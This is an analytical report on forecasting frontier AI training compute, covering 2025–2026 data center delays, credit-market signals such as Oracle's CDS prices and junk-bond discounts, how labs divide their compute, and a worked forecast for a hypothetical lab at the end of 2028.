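Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts find the chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images, measure them, and estimate how much heat they could remove. They then check the estimate against permits and company disclosures.

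In November 2025 Epoch AI used permits and construction progress to predict when five American sites would pass a gigawatt of facility power. It expected New Carlisle to reach that level in January 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 in February, Microsoft's Fayetteville site in March, Meta's Prometheus in May and OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, in July. These dated predictions are a good baseline because later images can show them to be wrong. But the 13 sites in Epoch's data center hub held only about 15% of the world's AI compute and mostly serve hyperscalers and frontier labs, so the hub's data would be slow to show a squeeze on small developers.

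SynMax, which analyzes satellite images for the energy and shipping industries, looks for early construction steps such as cleared land and foundations and compares them with permits, public statements and interviews. In spring 2026 it concluded that about 40% of the US AI data centers due that year would probably be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. This was a forecast, so it is weaker evidence than a count of data centers that opened late.

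SynMax's clearest example was a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle will equip for OpenAI. Developers planned ten buildings and promised delivery in the second half of 2026. In early April, images showed six cleared plots, with construction on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by December but considered 2027 more realistic. If the buildings are the same size, one would provide about 140 megawatts. OpenAI and Oracle said the work was on schedule. SB Energy said the same about its Milam County site, where SynMax could see only one building under construction.

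The research firm Sightline Climate has tracked 777 data center projects larger than 50 megawatts announced since January 2024. In February 2026 it estimated that 30% to 50% of the 140 projects due that year would run late, according to Latitude Media. In 2025, 26% of 110 projects ran late.

Sightline's estimate of delays may have been too low if measured in gigawatts. Developers planned to open 16 gigawatts in 2026, but only 5 were under construction in February. A large data center usually needs more than a year after its permits to get power, which suggests that about two-thirds of the planned capacity would not open in 2026. This gap may exist because larger projects are running later, or because some developers started work without announcing it.

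Construction could still grow despite the delays. The 16 gigawatts planned for 2026 were nearly three times what developers had built in 2025, so even if half of that capacity was delayed, 2026 would exceed 2025 by roughly 40%.

SynMax and Sightline blamed the delays on power, local opposition, and shortages of equipment and skilled workers. Lenders were eager at the time, and monthly sales of AI debt were still rising toward their June peak. Easy borrowing may have made the delays worse, because developers who can all borrow at once compete for the same electricians and transformers.

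### The episodes in order

| When | Credit signal | Construction or spending | Which came first | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to March 2025 | None | Analysts report that Microsoft has canceled leases, but its spending keeps rising | No credit signal to compare | Microsoft changed its plans |
| September to December 2025 | Oracle's CDS price climbs to 141 bp | Some of Oracle's sites for OpenAI slip from 2027 to 2028 | Credit signal | Debt moved the price; labor and materials delayed the sites |
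| March 2026 | Oracle's CDS price reaches 198 bp | Oracle and OpenAI drop an 800-megawatt expansion in Abilene | Dropped expansion, by three weeks | Financing and OpenAI's changing needs |
| June to September 2026 | Monthly AI debt sales fall from $113 billion to $23 billion | Hyperscalers do not cut their plans for lack of money | Credit signal, with no slowdown by November | Heavy earlier sales, politics and interest rates |
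| August 2026 onward | Banks shelve a bond for Anthropic's site in Hubbard, Texas | Texas freezes data center approvals on August 3 | Freeze | State politics and cautious bond buyers |
| September 2026 | Project Jupiter's loan trades at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar | Oracle gives notice of power delays | Loan price | Power problems and Oracle's debt |
| Autumn 2026 | New junk-bond sales pause for a time | Too early to see | Credit signal | Heavy supply and doubts about developers |
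| January to October 2026 | Mostly easy credit until September | At least 47 large US projects run late, withdraw or fail to win approval | Many of the projects | Power, permits, local opposition and some financing trouble |
| Late October to November 5, 2026 | Hyperscalers borrow $67 billion | Companies raise their total 2026 guidance | Same few weeks | Larger building plans |

In February 2025, stock analysts at TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts, and in March they said it had walked away from projects totaling about 2 gigawatts. Hyperscaler bond spreads did not start to widen until that September. Microsoft's commitments under leases that had not yet started went on to more than triple in a single fiscal year, so anyone who cut a forecast of its compute because of the cancellations would have been badly wrong. A large tenant drops some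 sites while signing for others, so only its total commitments are informative.

### Oracle's sites

Oracle's CDS price tripled between June and November 2025. In December, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had delayed some data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of labor and material shortages, according to Particle.news' *Oracle's AI Buildout Stumbles as Debt Costs Rise and Data-Center Timelines Slip*.

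A forecaster who had read Oracle's CDS price as a warning of delays would have looked right within three months, but probably by luck, because traders were worried about Oracle's debt, which has little to do with the supply of electricians in Texas. It would have been a mistake to read the price as a sign that Oracle would spend less. Oracle raised its fiscal 2026 capex plan by $15 billion that same quarter and later planned to spend even more in fiscal 2027.

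Financing was one reason Oracle and OpenAI dropped the Abilene expansion in March 2026. Their talks had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Oracle's CDS price gave no warning. It had been steady since the company's February bond sale and reached its spring peak about three weeks after the news.

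Meta almost immediately considered renting the site's expansion, and Nvidia helped arrange the talks with the developer, Crusoe. PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026) still expected the campus to grow from 1.2 gigawatts to 2. With Vera Rubin chips, the added 800 megawatts would hold about 1.8 million H100e. If Meta takes the space, OpenAI loses room for that much compute but the world's total capacity stays the same, so the episode matters mainly for forecasts of OpenAI's training runs.

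Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus that Oracle will rent, is harder to interpret. *AI債務市場急凍* (吳, 2026) reports that about $18 billion of the project's debt was on offer at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar in September 2026. Banks including Santander and Jefferies had planned to resell the loan, and would have lost $1.6 billion to $2 billion by selling all of it at those prices. A buyer who paid 90 cents and got the full amount back after three years would earn about 3.6 percentage points a year on top of the loan's interest. 吳 attributes the poor demand to construction delays, Oracle's debt and uncertainty about the site's power supply.

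On September 24, news broke that Oracle had sent the developer, a unit of Blue Owl, a force majeure notice, which companies use to excuse themselves from a contract when something outside their control goes wrong. Oracle sent it over possible delays in getting power, according to Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Duprey (2026) notes in *Oracle Declares Force Majeure on $165 Billion Project Jupiter Data Center* that the debt was already trading below face value that morning.

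The loan's price fell before the public learned of the notice, but the drop may not have predicted anything, because lenders already knew that the site's power was in doubt. The power problem probably caused both the drop and the notice.

The notice saves Oracle little money, which suggests that power was a real concern and not an excuse to escape the deal. Oracle cannot end the lease, and it pays the cost of the debt whatever happens. A source told Reuters that Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project and earns 9% a year on it during development, rising to about 11% when the campus is finished. A longer development period would therefore save Oracle about $60 million a year, while interest on $18 billion of debt, even at 6%, costs more than $1 billion a year. Oracle said the project was still on schedule to open in 2028.

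The notice did affect lenders. 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* cites a report by The Information that Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG, three banks that had helped lead loans for Oracle's sites, became more cautious about data center projects. One banker said the notice might lead some banks to ask for stricter protection or reassess their risk. If they do, a power problem at one site will have made other sites harder to finance.

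### Where the September figures come from

Many articles in October 2026 repeated that sales of AI debt had fallen 80% in three months. The figure comes from a Morgan Stanley report, which 高 summarizes in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*. The bank counted $113 billion of AI-related debt sales worldwide in June and about $23 billion in September. None of the September total was investment-grade debt sold in the United States.

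The size of the drop depends heavily on the starting point, and June was the highest month of the year. September's $23 billion was about 28% above the monthly average for 2025, when companies sold $216 billion in total. But September was weaker than its total makes it look, because the technology investor SoftBank alone sold about $10 billion of junk bonds and data center developers raised comparatively little.

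Debt sales can fall because lenders refuse to lend or because borrowers already have enough money. For the strongest hyperscalers, the evidence favors the second explanation. Amazon sold £4.25 billion of bonds that month, so it could still borrow. Six hyperscalers, counting Oracle and SpaceX, had already sold about $254 billion of debt in all currencies that year, mostly in the first half.

Morgan Stanley attributed the quiet month to companies having borrowed early in the year, political resistance to new sites, and higher interest rates that had forced some projects to renegotiate their terms. Interest rates alone cannot explain why AI borrowers disappeared from the US investment-grade market, because every borrower faced them. In late September, Reuters found that companies outside AI were selling bonds easily, often with far more orders than they could fill.

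The bank called the drop a pause and expected sales to recover in the fourth quarter. It had a commercial interest in that view, because it was leading a group of banks trying to resell AI debt. But it was right about the hyperscalers, which borrowed another $67 billion between late October and November 5, according to Goldman Sachs figures in MarketWatch. If that took two weeks, they were borrowing about six times as fast as they had on average earlier in the year.

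Companies needed to sell at least another $104 billion of debt after September to reach Morgan Stanley's June forecast of more than $570 billion for the year. The hyperscalers' $67 billion is almost two-thirds of that $104 billion, although the two banks may count different deals.

### Junk bonds and the weaker borrowers

All four high-yield data center bonds issued between July and the end of September sold for less than face value, compared with three of the ten issued in the year before that. If the seven discounts had fallen at random among the 14 deals, the chance that all of the latest four were discounted would be about 3.5%. The sample is small, but terms for developers had probably worsened.

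CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is building a data center for Meta, for example, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar with a 7.875% interest rate, and promised to repay some of the principal early. Meta is one of the safest tenants a developer can have, so buyers were probably asking for protection against construction delays and cost overruns. Morgan Stanley similarly said that spreads on secured data center bonds moved mainly with permits, power and uncertainty over leases. If that is right, part of the rise in these spreads is a reaction to delays that people other than bond investors can also see.

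No large deal had collapsed by the end of September. A portfolio manager at Manulife told The Information that companies were racing to bring capacity online and treated the cost of borrowing as secondary. Sales of new junk bonds paused for a time, either then or soon afterward. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported that in mid-October bankers were still marketing $5 billion of debt for an Anthropic-backed site in Norway, with high interest rates and a provision tied to credit ratings. Texas politics could not explain those terms for a Norwegian site, so lenders had become more cautious about data centers in general.

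CoreWeave suffered the most visible loss of confidence. Its shares fell by almost a quarter in one week in October, and the yield on one of its bonds rose above 15%, according to *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that summarizes reports from the Financial Times, Axios and The New York Times. The Times wrote that bond investors saw a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would miss its obligations. With government bonds at about 5%, the spread is 10 points, and the method used earlier for default insurance implies a 57% chance of default over five years, assuming 40% recovery. As with Oracle, part of the spread compensates investors for taking risk, so the real chance is lower.

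CoreWeave's chief executive called the price moves irrational. Whatever the odds of default, a company that has to pay 15% interest can profitably finance few projects. For example, borrowing at 15% to build a data center that earns 12% a year on its cost loses money.

### Texas and the Hubbard bond

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of Texas data centers that halted approvals of new projects until the audit was complete (Foley, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). The research group BloombergNEF estimated that 20% of the US data center pipeline was at risk of delay (Walton, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*, 2026), or nearly 50 gigawatts according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*. The US Energy Information Administration lowered a forecast in its August energy outlook because of the pause (Universal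 Asset Owners, *Texas Just Discovered It Has a Veto Over the AI Build*).

The audit covers fewer sites than those totals suggest. About 300 large data centers could face delays, but the order leaves out many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Most of the affected capacity was years from opening or would never have opened.

The best-known project to have its financing disrupted was Anthropic's site in Hubbard, Texas. Its developer, Nexus Data Centers, arranged a bridge loan of about $15 billion, a short-term loan meant to be replaced with longer-term debt. Octus' *Anthropic-Linked Nexus Data Centers Lining Up Roughly $15B in Bridge Financing* reported that the replacement would come in the fall. 董's *AI基建债成了烫手山芋* recounts that, two days after Abbott's order, the Financial Times described a plan by banks led by Morgan Stanley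 to move the debt into the bond market. The banks shelved the bond after the freeze.

The freeze came first, but it probably wasn't the only reason. The campus will have its own gas plant, so it depends less on ERCOT's approval than most Texas sites. Google's support for the debt begins only when the building is finished, so bondholders bear the construction risk, and the bankers expected junk ratings. Buyers were penalizing both in other deals that autumn.

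Shelving the bond also did little to stop the work. On August 20, more than two weeks after the freeze, Eagle Point Credit Management announced a loan that completed the funding of the first phase, according to w.media's *Eagle Point loan greenlights first phase of Nexus' hyperscale campus* (2026). *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026) reports that the loan was about $1.3 billion and part of a $16 billion package. Since the construction money was in place and a state filing gave October 2027 as the completion date, a forecaster would probably be wrong to remove Hubbard from the 2027 total because of the shelved bond.

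Banks that cannot resell a loan have less room to make the next one, so later projects become harder to finance. By August, banks had spent months looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on sites leased to Oracle. Hubbard's debt brings the total to about $65 billion. At the average debt per megawatt of Anthropic's five Fluidstack sites, that would pay for buildings with room for about 6 gigawatts of servers. Banks have presumably sold some of the debt, so the rest could be blocking loans for at most 6 gigawatts of new capacity.

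### Forty-seven projects

The Financial Times reported that RegLayer, a company that collects regulatory data, had counted at least 47 American data center projects that were delayed, were withdrawn or failed to win approval in 2026. The count covers only large projects, according to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026). *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) described all 47 as having fallen through, which is wrong for any that are only late.

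RegLayer's count of 47 is close to what Sightline forecast in February, when it expected 30% to 50% of 140 projects, or 42 to 70 data centers, to open late. The two counts aren't exactly comparable, because Sightline's projects were all due in 2026 and were not all American, while RegLayer's could have been due at any time. Still, the count of 47 isn't evidence that the autumn squeeze made delays more common than people expected when credit was easy.

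It is often hard to tell a delayed project from a dead one. Sightline had found only nine cancellations by February, but its analyst Olivia Wang said that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a development is dead, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026). Developers have little reason to announce that they have given up on a project. Forecasters should therefore treat a project that is delayed without a new date as much less likely to open than one that is postponed from March to September.

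Local politics stopped some projects that lenders might have funded. In July the developer Diode withdrew its proposed data center in Henderson County, Texas, because the project did not meet the governor's directives or local expectations, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott's Standards* (2026). Axios' *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott* (2026) reports that New York's governor ordered a one-year moratorium on hyperscale data centers that month and that Pennsylvania's governor added restrictions in August. The Financial Times counted more than 1,000 American communities that tried to restrict AI infrastructure during the year.

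Other projects stopped for lack of power. The Telegraph reported that Microsoft had withdrawn as the main tenant of the neocloud Nscale's planned site in Loughton, England, where the grid is unlikely to deliver power until the 2030s. Nscale said that its relationship with Microsoft had not changed.

Bernstein's estimate that only about 35% of the planned US pipeline is credible also dates from October. It is a judgment about how many announcements were ever realistic, and it is similar to the 32% chance of opening in the Ohio figures for a project at the load-study stage. Using it to lower a forecast that already discounts projects by stage would count the same doubt twice.

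### Spending plans by type of company

| Borrower | Access to money in autumn 2026 | Spending plans |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Open, at wider spreads than a year earlier | 2026 guidance rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October |
| Oracle | Open, but at 7% to 8.65% and alongside share sales | $90–95 billion for fiscal 2027 |
| Neoclouds | CoreWeave's bond yield above 15%; Nebius about 20% funded | Nebius plans 5 gigawatts at a cost of about $250 billion |
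| Developers | Bonds at a discount; SB Energy's share sale on hold | SB Energy needs $174 billion to build what it has contracted |

The strongest companies raised their spending plans through both stages of the squeeze. Only Microsoft made a small cut, in October, because of building delays, although it could borrow as much as it wanted.

Analysts also raised their forecasts for the largest companies. Morgan Stanley expected six hyperscalers to spend about $1.4 trillion on capex in 2027, compared with a consensus of $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion. Goldman Sachs raised its forecast of hyperscaler borrowing in 2027 between September and November. The forecasts they cut were for project borrowing. Morgan Stanley lowered its 2026 estimate for bonds backed by data center rents and mortgages to between $25 billion and $30 billion, which left only $5 billion to $10 billion for the last quarter.

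Weaker companies still had to raise most of the money they needed. Nebius would need about $200 billion more, equal to two-thirds of what hyperscalers had borrowed that year by early November. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and planned nearly 500,000. Its $45 billion contract with Anthropic also depends on financing, since Anthropic may be able to leave if Nscale fails to fund its West Virginia site or delivers it late. If lenders refuse to fund the site, Nscale could lose Anthropic as a tenant, which would make the site even harder to finance.

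Goldman Sachs expected access to the debt market in 2027 to be "somewhat uneven across issuers". Oliver Chambers, a portfolio manager at Clark Capital, told MarketWatch that borrowing could start more slowly in early 2027 while investors worked out the new political rules after the November elections. He expected the same number of data centers to be built, but over a longer period.

### Did credit cause the delays?

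A shortage of credit did not cause most of the delays reported up to the summer of 2026. SynMax and Sightline had identified them by April, when lenders were offering more money every month, and companies that could easily borrow were late too. Sightline found that smaller and newer developers had the most delays. A credit shortage would produce that pattern, but so would inexperience and a weaker claim on scarce equipment, and the timing fits those explanations better.

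From September the evidence is more mixed. Construction trouble made lenders cautious at Project Jupiter, and political trouble preceded the shelved Hubbard bond. Rising interest rates and the amount of AI debt would have raised borrowing costs even without these problems. Cautious lenders, whatever their reasons, can delay the next group of projects. That effect would take time to appear, because most projects that banks refuse to fund in October 2026 would not have opened until 2028 or 2029.

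| Signal | Verdict by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Canceled Microsoft leases, 2025 | False alarm |
| Oracle's CDS price, autumn 2025 | Early for the delays, probably by chance; false alarm for spending |
| Oracle's CDS price, March 2026 | Late for Abilene |
| Fall in AI debt sales, June to September 2026 | False alarm for hyperscalers; undecided for developers |
| Price of Project Jupiter's loan | Slightly early, but a reaction to the same power problem |
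| Shelved Hubbard bond | Late for the Texas freeze; false alarm so far for the site itself |
| Discounts on junk bonds and CoreWeave's yields | Undecided |

The effect of the squeeze is still unclear for borrowers with no other source of money. Compute from neoclouds should react first, since a chip loan can add capacity within a year, and loans that weren't made would mean fewer deliveries during 2027. Buildings will take longer, but SynMax's method could detect a change early. If images from the first half of 2027 show developers with junk ratings clearing as much land as they did a year before, the autumn squeeze didn't slow them either. If they clear much less while hyperscalers' own sites keep growing, a forecaster should lower compute estimates for 2028 and 2029, with the largest cuts for the labs that rent from those developers.

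## From data center capacity to a forecast of frontier training compute

A forecaster who knows how much data center capacity will open in 2028 still has to estimate what share of the chips a frontier lab will get, and what share of those the lab will use for a single training run. Both shares can change within months, much faster than anyone can build a data center. Training compute can therefore grow faster than total capacity for a while, or more slowly.

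### How much of the world's compute the labs use

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025. Chips take a few months to install, so probably only 12 to 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs were using then, counting both owned and rented chips.

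| Lab | H100e in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the chips running if the total was 16 million. Recommendation systems, smaller AI companies and other cloud customers used most of the rest. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between their labs and everything else.

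A lab's compute can grow faster than the world's total if the lab takes a larger share of it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal required no new construction, so a forecast based only on construction would have missed it.

The leading labs' compute cannot grow faster than the world total for long. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and about 80% after five. The compute of newly sold chips has since been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the world total also grew at that rate, the two labs would reach 80% in only three years. From then on, they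 could grow only as fast as the whole industry, and quadrupling their compute each year would require the world to more than double its AI spending annually. Credit signals about the whole market should therefore matter more for training compute in 2029 than in 2027.

### How labs divide their compute

Estimates of how labs split their compute among training, experiments and serving customers measure spending. They come from company filings, press reports and published details about models.

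| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Final training runs as a share of research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion, the larger share | The smaller share | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | No estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | No estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third | No estimate |
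| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | No estimate | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | No estimate | 12.3% |

The 2025 figures for Anthropic come from Epoch AI, which took them from press reports. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives the split for 2026. The last column comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which divides the estimated cost of training each company's released models by the company's research and training spending over a period starting and ending a quarter earlier. Most of that spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

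Final runs took only a minority of the money even at MiniMax and Z.ai, Chinese companies that spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI. The exact shares are much less certain. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, and three companies are too few to show whether labs behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments waste more chip time.

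If OpenAI used the same share of its compute for final training runs in 2025 as in 2024, that share was only about 5%. It could have doubled the compute for those runs by moving another 5% of its total from experiments or customers. Labs can therefore do a lot to protect a training run from a compute shortage, although running fewer experiments would probably make their later models weaker.

Customer demand reduces the number of chips available for training. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of compute to serve it. A lab that needs revenue to pay for its data centers may serve customers with chips it had planned to use for training. Better chips and software ease some of this shortage. Over a year, the capacity to run AI agents on the world's chips grew 4.6-fold, while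 the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Some of the compute that serves a lab's models may never be available for research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the lab may not control the chips these companies use to serve them. Counting those chips would raise OpenAI's 2025 compute total by perhaps 25% but add nothing to its training runs.

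### Training compute as a product

The earlier formula for training compute needs one more factor, the share of a lab's chips that the run gets:

C = N × P × f × T × u

Here f is that share, N is the number of chips the lab has, P is each chip's peak speed in calculations per second, T is the length of the run in seconds, and u is utilization, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve.

Suppose a lab had OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and gave 10% of them to one run for 100 days at 30% utilization. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 calculations a second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run would perform

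1.74 million × 10^15 × 0.10 × 8.64 million × 0.30 ≈ 4.5 × 10^26 calculations

This is close to the 5 × 10^26 estimated for Grok 4, the largest known run, though xAI had far fewer chips than OpenAI. On the same assumptions about length and utilization, Grok 4 needed about 193,000 H100e. That is 31% of what xAI had at the end of 2025, and a larger share of what it had when the run took place. A lab with a third as many chips can match a larger lab's biggest run by using three times the share of its own chips.

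Utilization is also uncertain. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu give 5% to 20% for it in one place and 1% to 10% in another. If a run spends half its time on pre-training at 30% and half on reinforcement learning at 10%, its average is 20%, and it performs a third fewer calculations for the same money than a run spent entirely on pre-training at 30%. A shift toward reinforcement learning could look like a slowdown in training compute even if the lab was spending more.

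P also depends on the number format. A chip runs faster when it stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, by about 50% for the chip that Denain and Wu used. Manufacturers often advertise new chips' speeds in low-precision formats, so a forecaster should check that P is the speed for the format the lab trains in.

### Two effects of a credit squeeze

When builders cannot borrow, labs get less new capacity. But a credit squeeze can also leave surplus chips that are cheap to rent. Which effect is larger depends mainly on why lenders pulled back.

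Some AI forecasters estimate the first effect by asking what a lab could afford if its models stopped improving much. They think OpenAI and Anthropic could each reach revenue of about $100 billion a year by selling roughly the capabilities they have now to more customers. Renting a gigawatt on a long contract costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so each lab could pay for about 5 gigawatts, including the compute it uses to serve customers. If the past trend continued, each lab would want 5 gigawatts for a single training system in 2028. Growth in training compute would therefore slow unless much better models brought in much more revenue. The forecasters add that later growth would depend more on debt, so a slowdown after that growth would do more damage than one that came soon.

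Anthropic has almost reached the assumed revenue. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates its annualized revenue at $80 billion at the end of October 2026, and some analysts expected Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. The 5-gigawatt figure is close to what the largest labs have now, so it describes a future in which their power capacity stops growing, though they could still replace old chips with better ones. Five gigawatts of Vera Rubin servers would provide about 15 million H100e, nearly nine times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

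In the argument for the second effect, cloud companies take most of the loss if AI demand disappoints. They have already paid for buildings and chips that take years of rent to pay off, while a lab can cut its research spending at short notice. The price of compute would then fall, which might leave the labs about as well off as before. Researchers elsewhere could also afford more compute for as long as the chips last.

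Rents could fall toward the cost of running the chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts that cost at about $0.9 billion a year for a one-gigawatt data center, less than a tenth of the $10 billion to $15 billion that a tenant pays.

This argument is weaker because the labs have made long commitments too. By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About half of that falls due before 2031, but its customers can leave at any time (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In a glut, Anthropic could move chips from customers to research, but it would still be paying the old price, while a lab with few commitments could rent at the new, lower one.

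Anthropic reported about $147 billion of cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit at the end of September, more than twice the $69.8 billion of commitments due over the following year. Those commitments are about 1.8 times its annualized third-quarter compute spending, so that spending should keep growing in 2027 unless suppliers deliver late or agree to change the contracts.

There was no surplus of compute in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute it had rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. The price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% earlier in the year, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record capex did not buy enough compute to meet demand. If lenders retreat while customers still want more than labs can serve, fewer data centers open, compute rents rise, and labs that depend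 on weak borrowers lose capacity. A surplus appears only if demand also falls or suppliers have already built too much.

In a shortage, capacity moves toward the companies with the most cash. Chip suppliers can sell a hyperscaler the chips that a neocloud can no longer pay for, if the hyperscaler has a building ready. When its rental contracts end, Google could also give DeepMind chips that it now rents to others. Total capacity would then shrink more than the largest lab's training run would, and the gap between the richest labs and the rest would widen.

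### A worked forecast for the end of 2028

This example uses illustrative numbers for a hypothetical lab. The lab has 12 gigawatts of server power at the end of 2027, which matches Epoch AI's reading of OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts. Its chips average 2 million H100e per gigawatt, or 24 million in all. During 2028 it adds another 8 gigawatts at a steady pace, all with Vera Rubin at about 3 million H100e per gigawatt. That addition is large but in line with labs' plans. 22V Research (2026) puts Anthropic's demand from Broadcom alone at 10 gigawatts in 2028.

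The lab would finish 2028 with 48 million H100e. Using 10% of them for 100 days at 30% utilization, it could start a run of

48 million × 10^15 × 0.10 × 8.64 million × 0.30 ≈ 1.2 × 10^28 calculations

If the lab splits its chips evenly between research and serving customers, two runs of this size in a year would use about 11% of its research and training compute, close to OpenAI's share in 2024.

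Extending the past trend of fivefold growth a year from Grok 4 gives a far higher figure, about 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2028. The lab would have to use half its chips on one run for about 225 days to reach it. The choice between these two baselines changes the forecast more than any credit signal could.

The next step is to sort the 8 gigawatts due in 2028 by who has to pay for them.

| Source of the new capacity | Server power | Could a squeeze in late 2026 delay it? |
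|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers with strong ratings | 4.0 GW | Unlikely |
| Neoclouds and developers with junk ratings, loans already signed | 1.6 GW | Unlikely |
| Neoclouds and developers with junk ratings, loans still to come | 2.4 GW | Yes |

Half of the new capacity comes from high-yield borrowers, but only 2.4 gigawatts, or 30%, still needs approval from their lenders. For a real lab, a forecaster would build this table site by site from loan announcements and company filings. Suppose the exposed projects are all delayed by the same amount.

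| | No delay | Six months late | Twelve months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server power at the end of 2028 | 20.0 GW | 18.8 GW | 17.6 GW |
| Chips | 48.0 million H100e | 44.4 million | 40.8 million |
| Largest run, if the lab cuts every use equally | 1.24 × 10^28 | 1.15 × 10^28 | 1.06 × 10^28 |
| Largest run, if the lab cuts only research and training | 1.24 × 10^28 | 1.06 × 10^28 | 0.87 × 10^28 |
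| Largest run, if the lab protects the run | 1.24 × 10^28 | 1.24 × 10^28 | 1.24 × 10^28 |

A twelve-month delay removes 12% of the lab's power but 15% of its compute, because the late buildings would have held its newest chips. If the lab takes no chips away from customers, research and training lose 30% of their compute. The lab could still keep the largest run at full size by raising the run's share of total compute from 10% to 11.8%. Forecasting the largest run therefore requires a guess about the lab's priorities, unlike forecasting the lab's total compute.

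The lab adds about 2 million H100e a month in 2028, so a delay that leaves it 7.2 million short sets it back 3.6 months. When capacity grows steadily, the setback equals the length of the delay times the share of new capacity delayed, which here is 30% of twelve months. The lab could rent replacements, but 2.4 gigawatts would cost $24 billion to $36 billion a year at long-term prices, and more at short notice.

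The exposed share matters as much as the length of the delay. A lab that got most of its new capacity through companies such as Oracle and SB Energy might have an exposed share of 60%, and a twelve-month delay would then leave it with 30% fewer chips. For a lab inside Alphabet, the exposed share might be close to zero.

### Updating the probability of a slowdown

The table shows what happens if projects slip, but the forecaster also needs the chance that they will. Let a slowdown mean that the lab ends 2028 with at least 10% fewer chips than in the baseline, so that the twelve-month delay counts and the six-month delay doesn't. Before looking at credit markets, the forecaster gives this a 20% chance. A credit signal then appears, such as a jump in developers' bond yields. Suppose this kind of signal appears in 70% of slowdowns and in 35% of other cases. The new probability is

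(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.35) = 0.14 / 0.42 ≈ 33%

These rates are also illustrative, because the AI buildout has produced too few clear cases to measure them. Several of its credit signals so far were false alarms. The result is most sensitive to the false-alarm rate. It is 26% if false alarms occur in 50% of other cases, and 47% if they occur in 20%.

The signal lowers the average compute forecast only slightly. If a slowdown reduces the lab's chips by 15%, raising the probability of a slowdown from 20% to 33% increases the expected loss from 3% to 5% and lowers the average forecast from 46.6 million H100e to 45.6 million. The wider range of outcomes is the more useful result, because a plan that fails if compute arrives late now has a 33% chance of failing, up from 20%.

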